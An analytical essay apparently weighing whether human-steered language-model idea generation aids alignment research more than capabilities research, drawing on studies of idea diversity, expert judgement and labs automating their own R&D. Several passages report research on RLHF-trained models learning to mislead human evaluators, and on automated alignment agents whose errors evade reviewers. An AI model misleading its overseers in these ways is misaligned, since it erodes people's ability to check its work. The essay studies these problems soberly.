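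About 12 per cent of the human ideas started from a need to connect separate literatures, methods or bodies of evidence, compared with 47 to 64 per cent of the language models' ideas. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5 per cent of the human ideas and 23 to 39 per cent of the models'. Giving the models summaries of the full papers didn't bring their ideas any closer to the human pattern. Extra reasoning before answering didn't either, in the two models on which Chen and colleagues tested it. With reasoning switched on, one small model's share of connecting ideas rose from 50 to 71 per cent.

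Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas scored slightly better than the human papers for naming a precise obstacle and avoiding generic language, but more than a third of them would have to address a different kind of gap to match the distribution in the human papers. A reader might be impressed by one such idea and notice the pattern only after reading several.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models. The human ideas came from thousands of research teams, and one researcher's lifetime of ideas would also look narrow beside them. They also came from published papers, which had survived experiments and peer review, so they exclude ideas that people tried and dropped, possibly including many failed combinations. Nobody carried out the models' ideas. The study therefore shows that the models repeat the same kinds of ideas, but not that those ideas lead to worse research.

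### Do base models widen the range?

Most of this evidence comes from models tuned to follow instructions, whereas janus used base models almost exclusively, partly because their output is more varied. Judging by its title, *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) supports that preference ("aligned" here means tuned).

Unpredictability makes a random number better, but a research idea also has to be right. In the invented session with Loom, one of the five continuations turned into a conference programme, which added variety but was useless.

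Whether the extra variety helps depends on how much it lowers average quality and how many continuations one reads. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 for a tuned model, and an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for a base model. These figures are all invented. The last column assumes that the reader's impression of an idea correlates with its real quality at only 0.5.

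| Model | Best of 5 | Best of 100 | Apparent best of 100, with a poor judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | 6.2 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| Base | 5.7 | 7.8 | 5.9 |

A researcher with perfect judgement has to read more than about 25 continuations before the base model becomes the better source of ideas. With the poorer judgement, she would have to read more than 10,000. Noisy judgement hurts the base model more because its advantage comes entirely from rare good ideas, which she has to recognise among many bad ones.

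janus's account fits the first part of this picture. janus found that GPT-3's first attempt was usually far below the best it could produce, hence the large batches at some forks. That is how one would work with a source whose average is low and whose spread is wide. The account doesn't tell us how good janus's judgement was, and the modest direct benefit to alignment research could mean that the good ideas were missing or that janus overlooked them.

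The 2026 experiments by Si and colleagues give some support to the case against tuning, and their setting is much closer to research than generating random numbers is. Besides searching for better ideas, they trained a model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for proposals that worked when the system carried them out. The average proposal improved, but the best ones did not, because the model converged on simple ideas. A company that tests every proposal automatically might accept that trade, but someone who reads a hundred continuations and keeps one would not. However, this was a special kind of training on a machine learning task, and ordinary assistant training may do either less or more harm to the best ideas.

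An easier way to get variety is to ask for it in the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their requests for metaphors, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 per cent of the answers they could classify. The effective number of ideas, which counts rare ideas for less than common ones, rose from 3.3 to about 4, a change small enough to be due to chance. More answers also became impossible to classify. The new wording clearly made the text more varied, but it may not have added many ideas. The same could be true of base models, and a test that measures only the variety of the text would not detect this.

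None of these experiments had people steer a model through a tree of continuations. They tested what the model contributes, while the argument in *Cyborgism* depends on what a skilled person adds. The experiments can show that the model's ideas are weaker and more repetitive than they look, but a skilled Loom user might still get more out of the model than an automatic ranking does. To test this, someone could give one group of researchers Loom with a base model, a second group an ordinary assistant and a third group neither, then have experts judge all the ideas blind and carry them out.

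### Thoughts that are rare in the training text

Steering helps less if the model rarely writes the kind of continuation a researcher needs. A critic raised this with janus in an online discussion before *Cyborgism* appeared. Language models might, for example, make work ten times faster in directions that look promising but lead nowhere, and only twice as fast in directions that lead to a solution. This could happen if the useful directions require patterns of thought that are rare or absent in the model's training text and hard to bring out by instruction.

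In principle everyone should still gain, because the useful work is twice as fast. But the critic worried that people would leave it for the easy directions. Researchers there would look far more productive, and their fast progress would seem to show that they had chosen well. Those in the harder directions would look ineffective, even to themselves. With a twofold speed-up, less useful work gets done than before once more than half of the people doing it have moved elsewhere.

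The critic called all this speculation. janus agreed the concern was valid but replied that any research method can make some directions look easier than they are, including posting work often to get feedback. janus also thought nobody understood research well enough to argue clearly that the problem wouldn't arise. In the meantime, people should allow for how easy an AI assistant makes it to write fluently at speed.

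janus's own experience gives the objection some support. GPT-3 had a knack, janus wrote, for coherent and interesting proposals in the manner of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had already published a good deal of his thinking online. That is what one would expect from a model that does best where it has examples to follow. It may be useful to have more proposals of a familiar kind, but the commenter who wanted wildly new ideas in alignment was asking for something else.

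The research ideas in the 2026 comparison support the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues compared what human ideas did with what ideas from two of the nine models did. "Integrate" was the main operation in 34 per cent of the models' ideas and 2 per cent of the human ones. Replacing one part of an existing method was the main operation in 9 per cent of the human ideas and 1 per cent of the models'. People also more often separated two things that others had treated as one, or formalised something. According to one alignment researcher, much of conceptual research consists of turning a vague notion into the right definition, which takes both of these skills.

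This evidence is only indirect, because Chen and colleagues didn't measure how common each kind of idea was in the training text. The gap was much the same across scientific fields, but they all have large published literatures, so the comparison can't show what happens in a field with a small one. A better test would give a model problems from fields with literatures of very different sizes and check whether its ideas are worse where the literature is smaller.

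Language models' tendency to connect ideas might even suit alignment research. *Cyborgism* suggests using a model's broad knowledge to notice when a problem has the same structure as one in another subject. A model that keeps proposing such links might have spared infra-Bayesianism researchers some of their rediscoveries. For this purpose, the relevant text only needs to be common in another subject.

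If the objection is right, language models help capabilities research more than alignment research. The estimates quoted earlier put the number of people working on machine learning at about 300 times the number working on technical safety, so a model has seen far more examples of how machine learning researchers think. It would probably be no better at inventing the next transformer than at finding a new framework for alignment, because both would be rare by definition. But capabilities research can also use ordinary ideas. Most of the past improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested were small, and a laboratory that finds another small improvement still saves compute. In conceptual alignment research, people in the field may have already considered and rejected the ordinary ideas.

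## Which field can better tell good ideas from bad ones?

Machine-generated ideas help researchers only if the researchers can pick out the good ones. Capabilities researchers have faster and clearer tests for this, which may be the most serious objection to the four-step argument. They can train a small model with a new method, compare its score with the old method's, and drop the new method if the score is no better. An alignment researcher with a new definition of what it means for a system to accept correction can do little except think about it and ask colleagues to do the same. The same supply of ideas could therefore help capabilities research more, even if alignment research needs ideas more.

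### What a better test is worth

Suppose again that the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, and that a researcher picks whichever of ten seems best to her. With perfect judgement, her pick would be on average 1.54 standard deviations better than a random idea. With imperfect judgement, the gain is 1.54 times the correlation between perceived and true quality. If the correlation is 0.9, representing a field with a good test, she gains 1.39 standard deviations. If it is 0.2, a guess for a field that relies on impressions, she gains 0.31. Choosing from twenty ideas instead of ten adds 0.33 times the correlation, which is 0.30 in the first field and 0.07 in the second.

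With these numbers, the field with the good test gains four and a half times as much from the same tool. Better judgement would help the other field much more than a longer list would, because raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.3 helps as much as going from ten ideas to about 60.

The calculation assumes that perceived quality also follows a bell curve and rises in a straight line with true quality, that the ideas are independent, that they are equally good and equally varied in both fields, and that reading them takes no time. Language models repeat themselves, so ten continuations may be worth only six or seven independent ones. And if a few ideas are worth far more than all the others, as the transformer was, a bell curve understates the value of a good test.

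Improving ideas by one standard deviation may also matter more in one field than in the other. If a lack of good ideas limits alignment research but hardly limits capabilities research, alignment could still speed up more from a smaller improvement in its ideas. With correlations of 0.2 for alignment and 0.9 for capabilities, each unit of improvement would have to matter at least 4.5 times as much in alignment.

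### Taste and tests in machine learning

Capabilities researchers' advantage doesn't seem to come from better judgment. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from published papers and asked experts which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Twenty-five natural language processing researchers, five per topic, judged 45 pairs and spent about nine minutes on each. The majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9 per cent), no better than chance. Counting only the best expert on each topic raised this to 60 per cent, but those experts were chosen by their results on the same pairs, so some of the difference is luck.

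Under the bell-curve assumption, 60 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. Experts might do better on a raw batch of ideas, because published methods have already passed some selection and are harder to tell apart. But the experts often preferred the more mathematically complex method when it was worse, and that kind of error would also matter in a raw batch.

People do somewhat better when they can examine finished work. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program written by a language model was correct. They could run it and write their own tests. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with the program's correctness. The table applies these figures to the selection example. The code figure fits only roughly, because it comes from right-or-wrong verdicts.

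| How people judge the ideas | Correlation | Gain from the apparent best of 10 | Added by 10 more ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dependable test (invented) | 0.9 | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| Ten minutes with a finished program | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| The best experts' predictions of benchmark results | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Impressions of a conceptual argument (invented) | 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

A capabilities laboratory can move from the third row to the first by running the experiment, but that takes compute, which is what the laboratory lacks most if premise 1 is right. If it has enough compute to test only one idea in ten, it has to choose that idea by taste, and gains at best 0.48 standard deviations instead of 1.39. So the more a lack of compute limits capabilities research, the less it can use its better tests on many new ideas, which weakens the objection.

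Small experiments take little compute, though, and most of the ordinary improvements that Gundlach and colleagues examined gave about the same gain at every size. Capabilities research therefore has a clear advantage in telling good ordinary ideas from bad ones, but its advantage is much less clear for the rare ideas whose value appears only at scale.

Past results can also reduce the number of experiments needed to test ideas. Wen, Si and their co-authors trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs whose winners they knew. It then picked the winner in 77 per cent of 1,585 newer pairs, up from about half before training. It was right for 64.4 per cent of the experts' 45 pairs and reached 63.6 per cent on a small set of unpublished projects, so the 77 per cent may not carry over to new kinds of ideas. Even 64 per cent corresponds to a correlation of more than 0.4, with almost no new experiments.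 Nobody could train such a judge for conceptual alignment research this way, because there is no collection of 6,000 pairs of rival definitions with known winners.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute offered an explanation for the difference between the fields. They call a research task crisp if people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it.

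Both fields contain both kinds of task, but Bowkis and colleagues think alignment has more fuzzy ones. Capabilities researchers usually want to improve something they can measure, so they can train a model, score it, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful system would do serious harm once people rely on it, and they can't safely find out by trying it. So they study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. Even when those measurements are precise, someone has to judge how far the results apply to the powerful system.

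People can do some fuzzy tasks well. Most can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't define how they know. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is *systematically* wrong. Their historical example is the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. Physicists gave it up after experiments and a better theory forced them to. Fields that can easily test their hypotheses usually recover from such mistakes, but recovery has been harder in fields such as psychology. In alignment, people might discover only after a system's release that they were wrong to judge it safe.

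The paper is about AI agents that do alignment research and eventually assemble the evidence that the next system is safe. It gives five reasons why the agents' errors would be harder for people to catch than human errors, and three of them apply at least partly to a person choosing among samples.

The most important factor is optimisation pressure. Agents trained on human approval learn to produce work that looks right, so the errors that remain are mostly those that reviewers miss. A base model hasn't been trained this way, but a person who keeps the most convincing continuation applies a similar pressure herself. Suppose she picks the best-looking of ten ideas, and the correlation between how good an idea seems and how good it is is 0.2. On average, her pick will seem 1.54 standard deviations above the mean but be only 0.31 above it. Unless she discounts her impression heavily, she will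 overrate the idea by more than a standard deviation.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested, which reviewers wouldn't think to look for. A base model's errors may look more familiar because it imitates human writing. But a confident sentence from a careful colleague is some evidence that the claim is true, while a base model can write the same sentence without anyone having thought it through.

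The third reason is that research by similar agents will tend to contain similar errors. This is a small problem when one person uses Loom, but a large part of a small field might use the same model. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review of work on people and AI creating together, warns that people's choices become correlated when they rely on one model both to propose ideas and to rank them. Alignment researchers might then mistake agreement for independent confirmation.

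Bowkis and colleagues also mention two other problems, the volume of automated research and arguments that people can't follow. These matter less here because someone who builds an essay paragraph by paragraph reads all of it and can delete any step she doesn't understand.

In a footnote, Bowkis and colleagues add that steering a body of research is itself fuzzy and hard to supervise, because it requires judging which directions are worth pursuing. A Loom user makes small judgements of this kind at every fork. If Bowkis and colleagues are right that such judgements are hard to supervise, human steering can introduce undetected errors as well as protect against them.

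### Work that experiments or proofs can check

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it, which divides alignment research itself instead of separating it from capabilities research. Some work is judged mainly by whether a number went up, and capabilities research has a lot of this. He places most empirical alignment research in what he calls normal science, where experiments and mathematical proof test ideas, although people still have to interpret the results. Where neither helps much, people have to think, argue and reach a view without ever seeing the answer. He puts conceptual alignment research in this group, along with philosophy and futurism, and considers humanity's record of evaluating such work pretty weak.

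The division is based on how people check an idea, whatever kind of thinking produced it. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but by Carlsmith's definition it wasn't conceptual research, because physicists could test its predictions. Similarly, one of the five topics in the prediction study was alignment, in the narrow sense of methods that benchmarks can score. The experts' guesses were poor overall, but benchmarks could settle the alignment questions.

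For the four-step argument, this means that idea generation would be most useful to conceptual researchers, who are the most likely to lack good ideas but have the fewest means of recognising them.

Carlsmith nevertheless thinks there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, and several of his reasons concern evaluation. Companies also want AI to produce other work that is hard to score, such as business strategies and new approaches to curing cancer, so they have strong commercial reasons to find better ways of judging it. Some conceptual questions become testable as models improve, as has already happened with parts of the discussion of deceptive AI. AI systems that do empirical alignment research could also run huge numbers of experiments on evaluation itself, such as testing whether people judge a claim better after two AI systems have debated it. Carlsmith is also cautiously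 optimistic that building systems as good at alignment research as the best human experts won't require major conceptual advances that experiments can't check.

These are reasons for hope about alignment, but they give less support to human-steered text generation. If most of the necessary work is empirical, a tool that supplies conceptual ideas matters less. Better ways of judging unscored work would also be available to capabilities researchers, though conceptual researchers have more room to improve. In the selection example, raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.5 improves the idea picked from ten by 0.46 standard deviations on average, while a field already at 0.9 can gain at most 0.15.

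In the comments on *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, one reader argued that the difference between the fields may be permanent, because capabilities research can ultimately be checked against revenue or chip production, while the only check on alignment research is fallible human judgement. Carlsmith agreed that capabilities research may well be inherently easier to automate. In the essay, he also points out that a laboratory can try again after a failed training run, but may not get a second chance after trusting a flawed argument that a dangerous system is safe.

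### An expert at every fork

Defenders of human-steered generation can fairly answer part of this by pointing out that people in most studies of machine ideas judge finished proposals. A Loom user instead judges every step, and her knowledge of the field shapes what the model writes next.

The reply has some mathematical support. Suppose an essay has ten parts that contribute equally and independently to its quality, and a researcher picks the apparent best of five continuations for each part. Her average gain, in standard deviations of whole-essay quality, is 3.7 times the correlation between her judgments and actual quality. If she instead picked the apparent best of 50 finished essays, she would gain only 2.25 times that correlation and have to read ten times as much. At a correlation of 0.2, steering gains 0.74 standard deviations and choosing among finished essays gains 0.45. At 0.4,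 steering gains 1.47, which is more than someone with a nearly perfect test gains by picking one finished idea out of ten.

But steering also widens the gap between how good an essay seems to the researcher and how good it is. The finished essay seems to her 3.7 standard deviations better than an unsteered one, however well her judgments correlate with actual quality. If that correlation is 0.2, four-fifths of the apparent improvement isn't real. A single false step can also ruin an argument's conclusion. In that case, if she chooses a sound continuation nine times out of ten, a ten-step argument will be sound only about 35 per cent of the time.

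The reply therefore depends on how well people judge fluent text one piece at a time. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) argues that evaluators can mistake the polish of machine-written ideas for quality, and suggests rewriting all ideas in one plain format before scoring them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews studies in which users took a fluent style or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

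Fluency may not distort the choice among continuations much at a fork in Loom, since the same model wrote them all and they are about equally fluent. A more likely mistake is to keep one of the five when none is good enough, or to prefer it to a clumsy but better sentence of one's own. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports an experiment consistent with this. Participants who saw an AI system's recommendations needed less evidence to say yes than those who didn't, although their overall performance was no different. Their threshold also shifted as they kept using the system, while the threshold of participants without recommendations stayed stable.

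Giving reasons along with the recommendation may not help. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators screen 48 early proposals. Some worked alone, some saw an AI system's recommendation, and some saw a recommendation with a written explanation. The explanations made people rely on the system more without improving their own judgement. They also seemed to lead evaluators to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential. A continuation in Loom is a piece of argument, so it usually comes with its own reasons, and some alignment researchers want unconventional ideas more than any other kind.

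Lane and colleagues studied rapid screening, and an expert who spends an afternoon on one essay may judge more carefully. Expertise probably matters a good deal. *Exploring the Collaborative Co-Creation Process with AI* (2025) describes novices who made music with AI. One student recalled that "at first, every idea was like a good idea", as we would expect if novices' judgments had almost no correlation with quality. The human selection in the 2024 study by Si and colleagues is weak evidence that an expert can do better, but the reviewers, like the selector, were judging untested proposals, so they may just have shared the selector's taste.

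Flattery in the ordinary sense is more of a danger with assistants than with base models. Wen, Zhong and their co-authors compared how people judged a model's answers before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. When the answers were programs, people misjudged 31 per cent of them before the training and 46 per cent after it. They approved a larger share of the programs after the training, but the share that were correct hardly rose. If training for approval makes errors harder to see, that is another reason to use a base model.

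However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs caused much of this result. In the reading comprehension experiments, the training setup cut the passages so short that about 87 per cent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. This made it hard for the model to learn to answer correctly, which may explain why it would learn to be persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the three experiments, the training seemed to make the model much more accurate instead. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

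A base model isn't trained to please its user, but it continues whatever text she gives it. If her draft argues confidently for one view, most continuations will probably argue for it too, and she may take this as support. She also can't tell from five continuations what is missing from all five. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay made this point about AI reviewers, saying that a person can usually check a gap the model finds in an argument but can't verify its report that there are none. Carlsmith replied that capabilities researchers face much the same difficulty when they ask a model for a better design than the transformer. But they can at least measure whether the design they get is an improvement.

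As a precaution, a researcher can write down her own next step before she generates any continuations. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes research in which people relied less on wrong AI advice if they had to make a provisional decision first. But experts who did this were also less likely to use the advice when the AI was more accurate than they were. A Loom user who always preferred her own next step would gain nothing from the tool.

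Practice may not make people much better judges either, at least where no test corrects them. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought that people differ greatly in their ability to judge ideas by plausibility and consistency alone. In ordinary sciences, those who judge well can eventually persuade the rest with evidence, which is why "bad scientific ideas can die, while bad philosophy ideas live forever". If this is right, a few alignment researchers may have the judgement to steer a model very well, but their colleagues cannot reliably identify them. By contrast, anyone who doubted that the best experts' 60 per cent in the prediction study was more than luck could test them on another 45 pairs.

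## What changes when AI laboratories automate their own idea generation?

Owen's interviewees wrote and debugged their own code, and OpenAI's 2024 budget paid for experiments that people had set up. By mid-2026, however, AI agents wrote most of the code at Anthropic, and OpenAI's researchers were handing them longer and harder tasks. This changes how a project's time is divided between ideas, engineering and compute, and the four-step argument depends on that division. The change matters even more if the agents have also begun to supply the ideas.

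### Which parts of research the agents do

Most of what outsiders know about automated idea generation at AI laboratories comes from the companies themselves. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues described the evidence as almost entirely dependent on what companies chose to release. The fullest accounts since then, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), are both self-reported.

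OpenAI classifies its researchers' use of agents using a scheme from Epoch AI, which divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them. Human-steered text generation belongs mainly in the design phase. The table combines the two companies' accounts and leaves out the communication phase.

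| Stage | What agents do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Very little; high-level planning is a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's agents produce | Set priorities |
| Proposing ideas | Suggest next steps; in one Anthropic alignment project, design every experiment | Judge which ideas to pursue |
| Writing code | Wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026 | Direct and review |
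| Running experiments | Monitor runs, trace crashes, speed up code | Decide what to scale up or pause |
| Interpreting results | Test and evaluate other people's ideas | Decide which results to trust and when to give up |

Agents do best where someone has already set the goal. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These speedups depend on how inefficient the original program was, so real training runs did not become 52 times faster.

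In September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, however, researchers had stepped in at least once during more than half of its successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

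Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February 2026. The index rates work from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy), using internal records such as Slack messages. Claude leads a task, at level 4, if it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. It would also identify the problem only at level 5, and Anthropic rates none of the measured work at that level. Claude can therefore lead a task when a person thought of the question. The 26 per cent also covers all research and development, so it could have risen sharply through coding alone while people still supplied nearly all the ideas.

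Anthropic came closer to measuring ideas with a test of research judgement. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in early 2026 when a researcher took a detour before getting back on track, for example while working out why a training run kept crashing. Claude models received only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, given the session's outcome, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

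This sample favours the models, as Anthropic acknowledges, because it contains only moments when the researcher could have done better. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. If the researcher could have done better at one moment in five (an invented figure), Mythos Preview would have the better step in about 29 per cent of all cases. A researcher who always followed it would usually do worse than on her own, but one who sensed when she was going wrong could gain a lot. Much the same is true of people choosing among continuations in Loom. The sessions were also mostly troubleshooting, which is very different from thinking of a new research direction.

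### How much faster is the research?

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research employees how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which Anthropic thinks is somewhat too high. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports and found that it provided little evidence, partly because of its size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

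Anthropic then gave METR access to much of its internal data from August to October. METR reported on 5 November that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main findings. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty.

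In September, Anthropic had still found no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. This can be reconciled with METR's report. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times, which is less than double. METR also had newer evidence. Its figure is higher than the speed-up of about 1.7 that Anthropic gave in the document published with its model Haiku 5.5, mainly because METR's figure includes models that Anthropic has not released.

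Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. He also said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR acknowledges that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, so it may overstate the real improvement. For the same reason, the index has little bearing on conceptual alignment research.

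Even if the doubling is real, it is hard to tell how near Anthropic is to the limit that compute sets. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, users of the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated such answers as very weak evidence. If they are right anyway, the earlier production function, with the weight on compute at 0.5 and r at −1, which makes compute hard to replace, implies that research goes 1.85 times as fast. But if labour has really increased only fourfold and r is −0.2, research goes 1.9 times as fast. METR's estimate doesn't show which of these is the case.

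If r is −1, the laboratory has nearly reached its ceiling of twice the original pace, and another 20 per cent of labour would add only about 1 per cent to the pace. Anthropic's acceleration would then resemble the growth spurt that Cunningham and colleagues describe, and would soon stall. If r is −0.2, the ceiling is still far off, and the same extra labour would add about 8 per cent.

METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This is some evidence for the more flexible case, but METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the investigation and has little confidence in its final view. A laboratory limited by compute can also still make steady progress if it keeps buying processors.

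There is much less outside evidence on open-ended research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) reports two case studies. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. This is a very small sample, though it fits the companies' own accounts, which describe agents as better at carrying out research than at judging it.

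### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. From this figure, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents alone have made researchers more than twice as productive, assuming that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be. Others at METR disagree with him.

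The simplest model of this kind has an elasticity of substitution of 1 between coding and everything else a researcher does. If coding is a third of the work, eight times as much code with the rest unchanged doubles research output (8<sup>1/3</sup> = 2). If coding is half the work, output increases by a factor of about 2.8.

A commenter on Kwa's post considered the opposite assumption, that every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. If the other work used to take half of a researcher's time, even instant coding could at most double her research and the useful code it requires. An eightfold increase in code far exceeds that, so either much of the new code adds nothing to research, or code has replaced some of the thinking. For example, a researcher who once spent a day working out which of five variants to try can now have an agent write all five.

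This kind of replacement makes ideas and judgement less scarce, as long as the five variants are cheap to run. Another reader wrote that they could now test more product ideas, faster and for less money, but found good ones about as often as before. For many software products, a test requires little beyond the code, but in capabilities research it also requires processors.

### Whether compute or judgement becomes scarce

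If engineering took much less effort, compute could be left as the main constraint on capabilities research, which would strengthen premise 1 of the four-step argument. Alternatively, the main constraint could be choosing which experiments to run. Capabilities research would then be limited more by ideas and have more to gain from a brainstorming tool.

As a first approximation, suppose a capabilities project needs 10 days of idea generation, 50 of engineering and 40 of waiting for experiments. A conceptual alignment project needs 50 days of idea generation, 10 of engineering and 40 of writing, discussion and criticism. These figures are invented. The table shows how many days each project then takes.

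| Change | Capabilities project | Conceptual alignment project |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Ideas arrive twice as fast | 95 | 75 |
| Engineering takes no time | 50 | 90 |
| Both | 45 | 65 |

Once engineering takes no time, ideas take up 20 per cent of the capabilities project's time instead of 10. Doubling the speed of idea generation then makes that project 1.11 times as fast, up from 1.05, and the alignment project 1.38 times as fast, up from 1.33. Alignment still gains much more from the brainstorming tool, so on this simple accounting, automating engineering weakens step 4 only slightly.

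But coding agents, by taking over the engineering, have doubled the pace of capabilities research and sped up conceptual alignment research by only 11 per cent. With Loom as well, capabilities research is 2.2 times as fast as at the start and alignment research 1.5 times. Loom has therefore narrowed the relative gap that the coding agents opened. Language models as a whole still favour capabilities research, even though Loom alone favours alignment.

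In the capabilities project, waiting for experiments takes up 40 of the remaining 50 days, which fits OpenAI's expectation that compute may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. An incident in August 2026 also supports this view. After early evidence that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities, OpenAI required researchers to run it in more secure environments. Over the next week, the number of processors assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent. An increase in reinforcement learning on other models offset about 85 per cent of the fall.

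Researchers seem to have had plenty of other uses for those processors within days. If they had been short of experiments to run, more of the processors would probably have stood idle. The figures don't show whether those uses were valuable, and some researchers may have moved the same experiments to a weaker model.

Agents also use a lot of compute. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of agent time a day at the prices it charges customers, and one researcher in ten was using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million per person. A laboratory can now use the same processors to run an experiment or to think about which experiment to run. If an hour of automated thinking prevents more than an hour of wasted experiments, the laboratory should do more of it. Research that is limited by compute can therefore also be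 short of good ideas, because generating ideas and running experiments use the same processors.

Automating engineering also makes judgement more valuable, because a laboratory can then set up more experiments than it has the compute to run. Suppose a laboratory's engineers used to set up ten experiments a month, and it had enough processors to run all ten. Better judgement about which to run would have made no difference. Now agents set up 100 a month, but the processors can still run only ten, so the laboratory picks the ten that look best. If its judgements correlate with true quality at 0.31, as those of the best experts in the prediction study did, the average experiment it runs improves by about 0.54 standard deviations. At a correlation of 0.5, it improves by about 0.86 standard deviations.

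Anthropic reports an "explosion of new ideas, initiatives, tools, and simulations" among its staff, far more than it can pursue. Human review of code has also become a bottleneck. Anthropic thinks people are still better than AI at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

However, Anthropic doubts that progress depends heavily on such judgement. It argues that ideas on the scale of the transformer come years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. On this view, the pace depends mainly on how many experiments a laboratory can run and how quickly. That is close to premise 1, but Anthropic offers it as a general observation and doesn't measure it. Gundlach and colleagues, however, found that most of the past progress they could explain came from two changes, so great ideas may be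 responsible for most of the gains even if they are rare.

Frontier laboratories therefore seem to have little need for more ideas but a growing need to choose well among the ones they have. A tool that mainly produces more continuations would help them little, as the four-step argument predicts, but anything that improved their choices could help a great deal.

### What a person at the fork still adds

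Steering by hand adds little where a laboratory can test ideas automatically. Suppose a model can produce about 200 distinct ideas on a topic, as in the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, and that the quality of the ideas follows a bell curve. If the laboratory tests all 200 and the results have a correlation of 0.9 with true quality, the top-scoring idea is on average about 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. In the earlier example, a person steering through ten forks gained 3.7 standard deviations multiplied by the correlation between her judgement and true quality. She would therefore need a correlation of 0.67 to do as well, far above the 0.49 that programmers reached when they could see a finished program.

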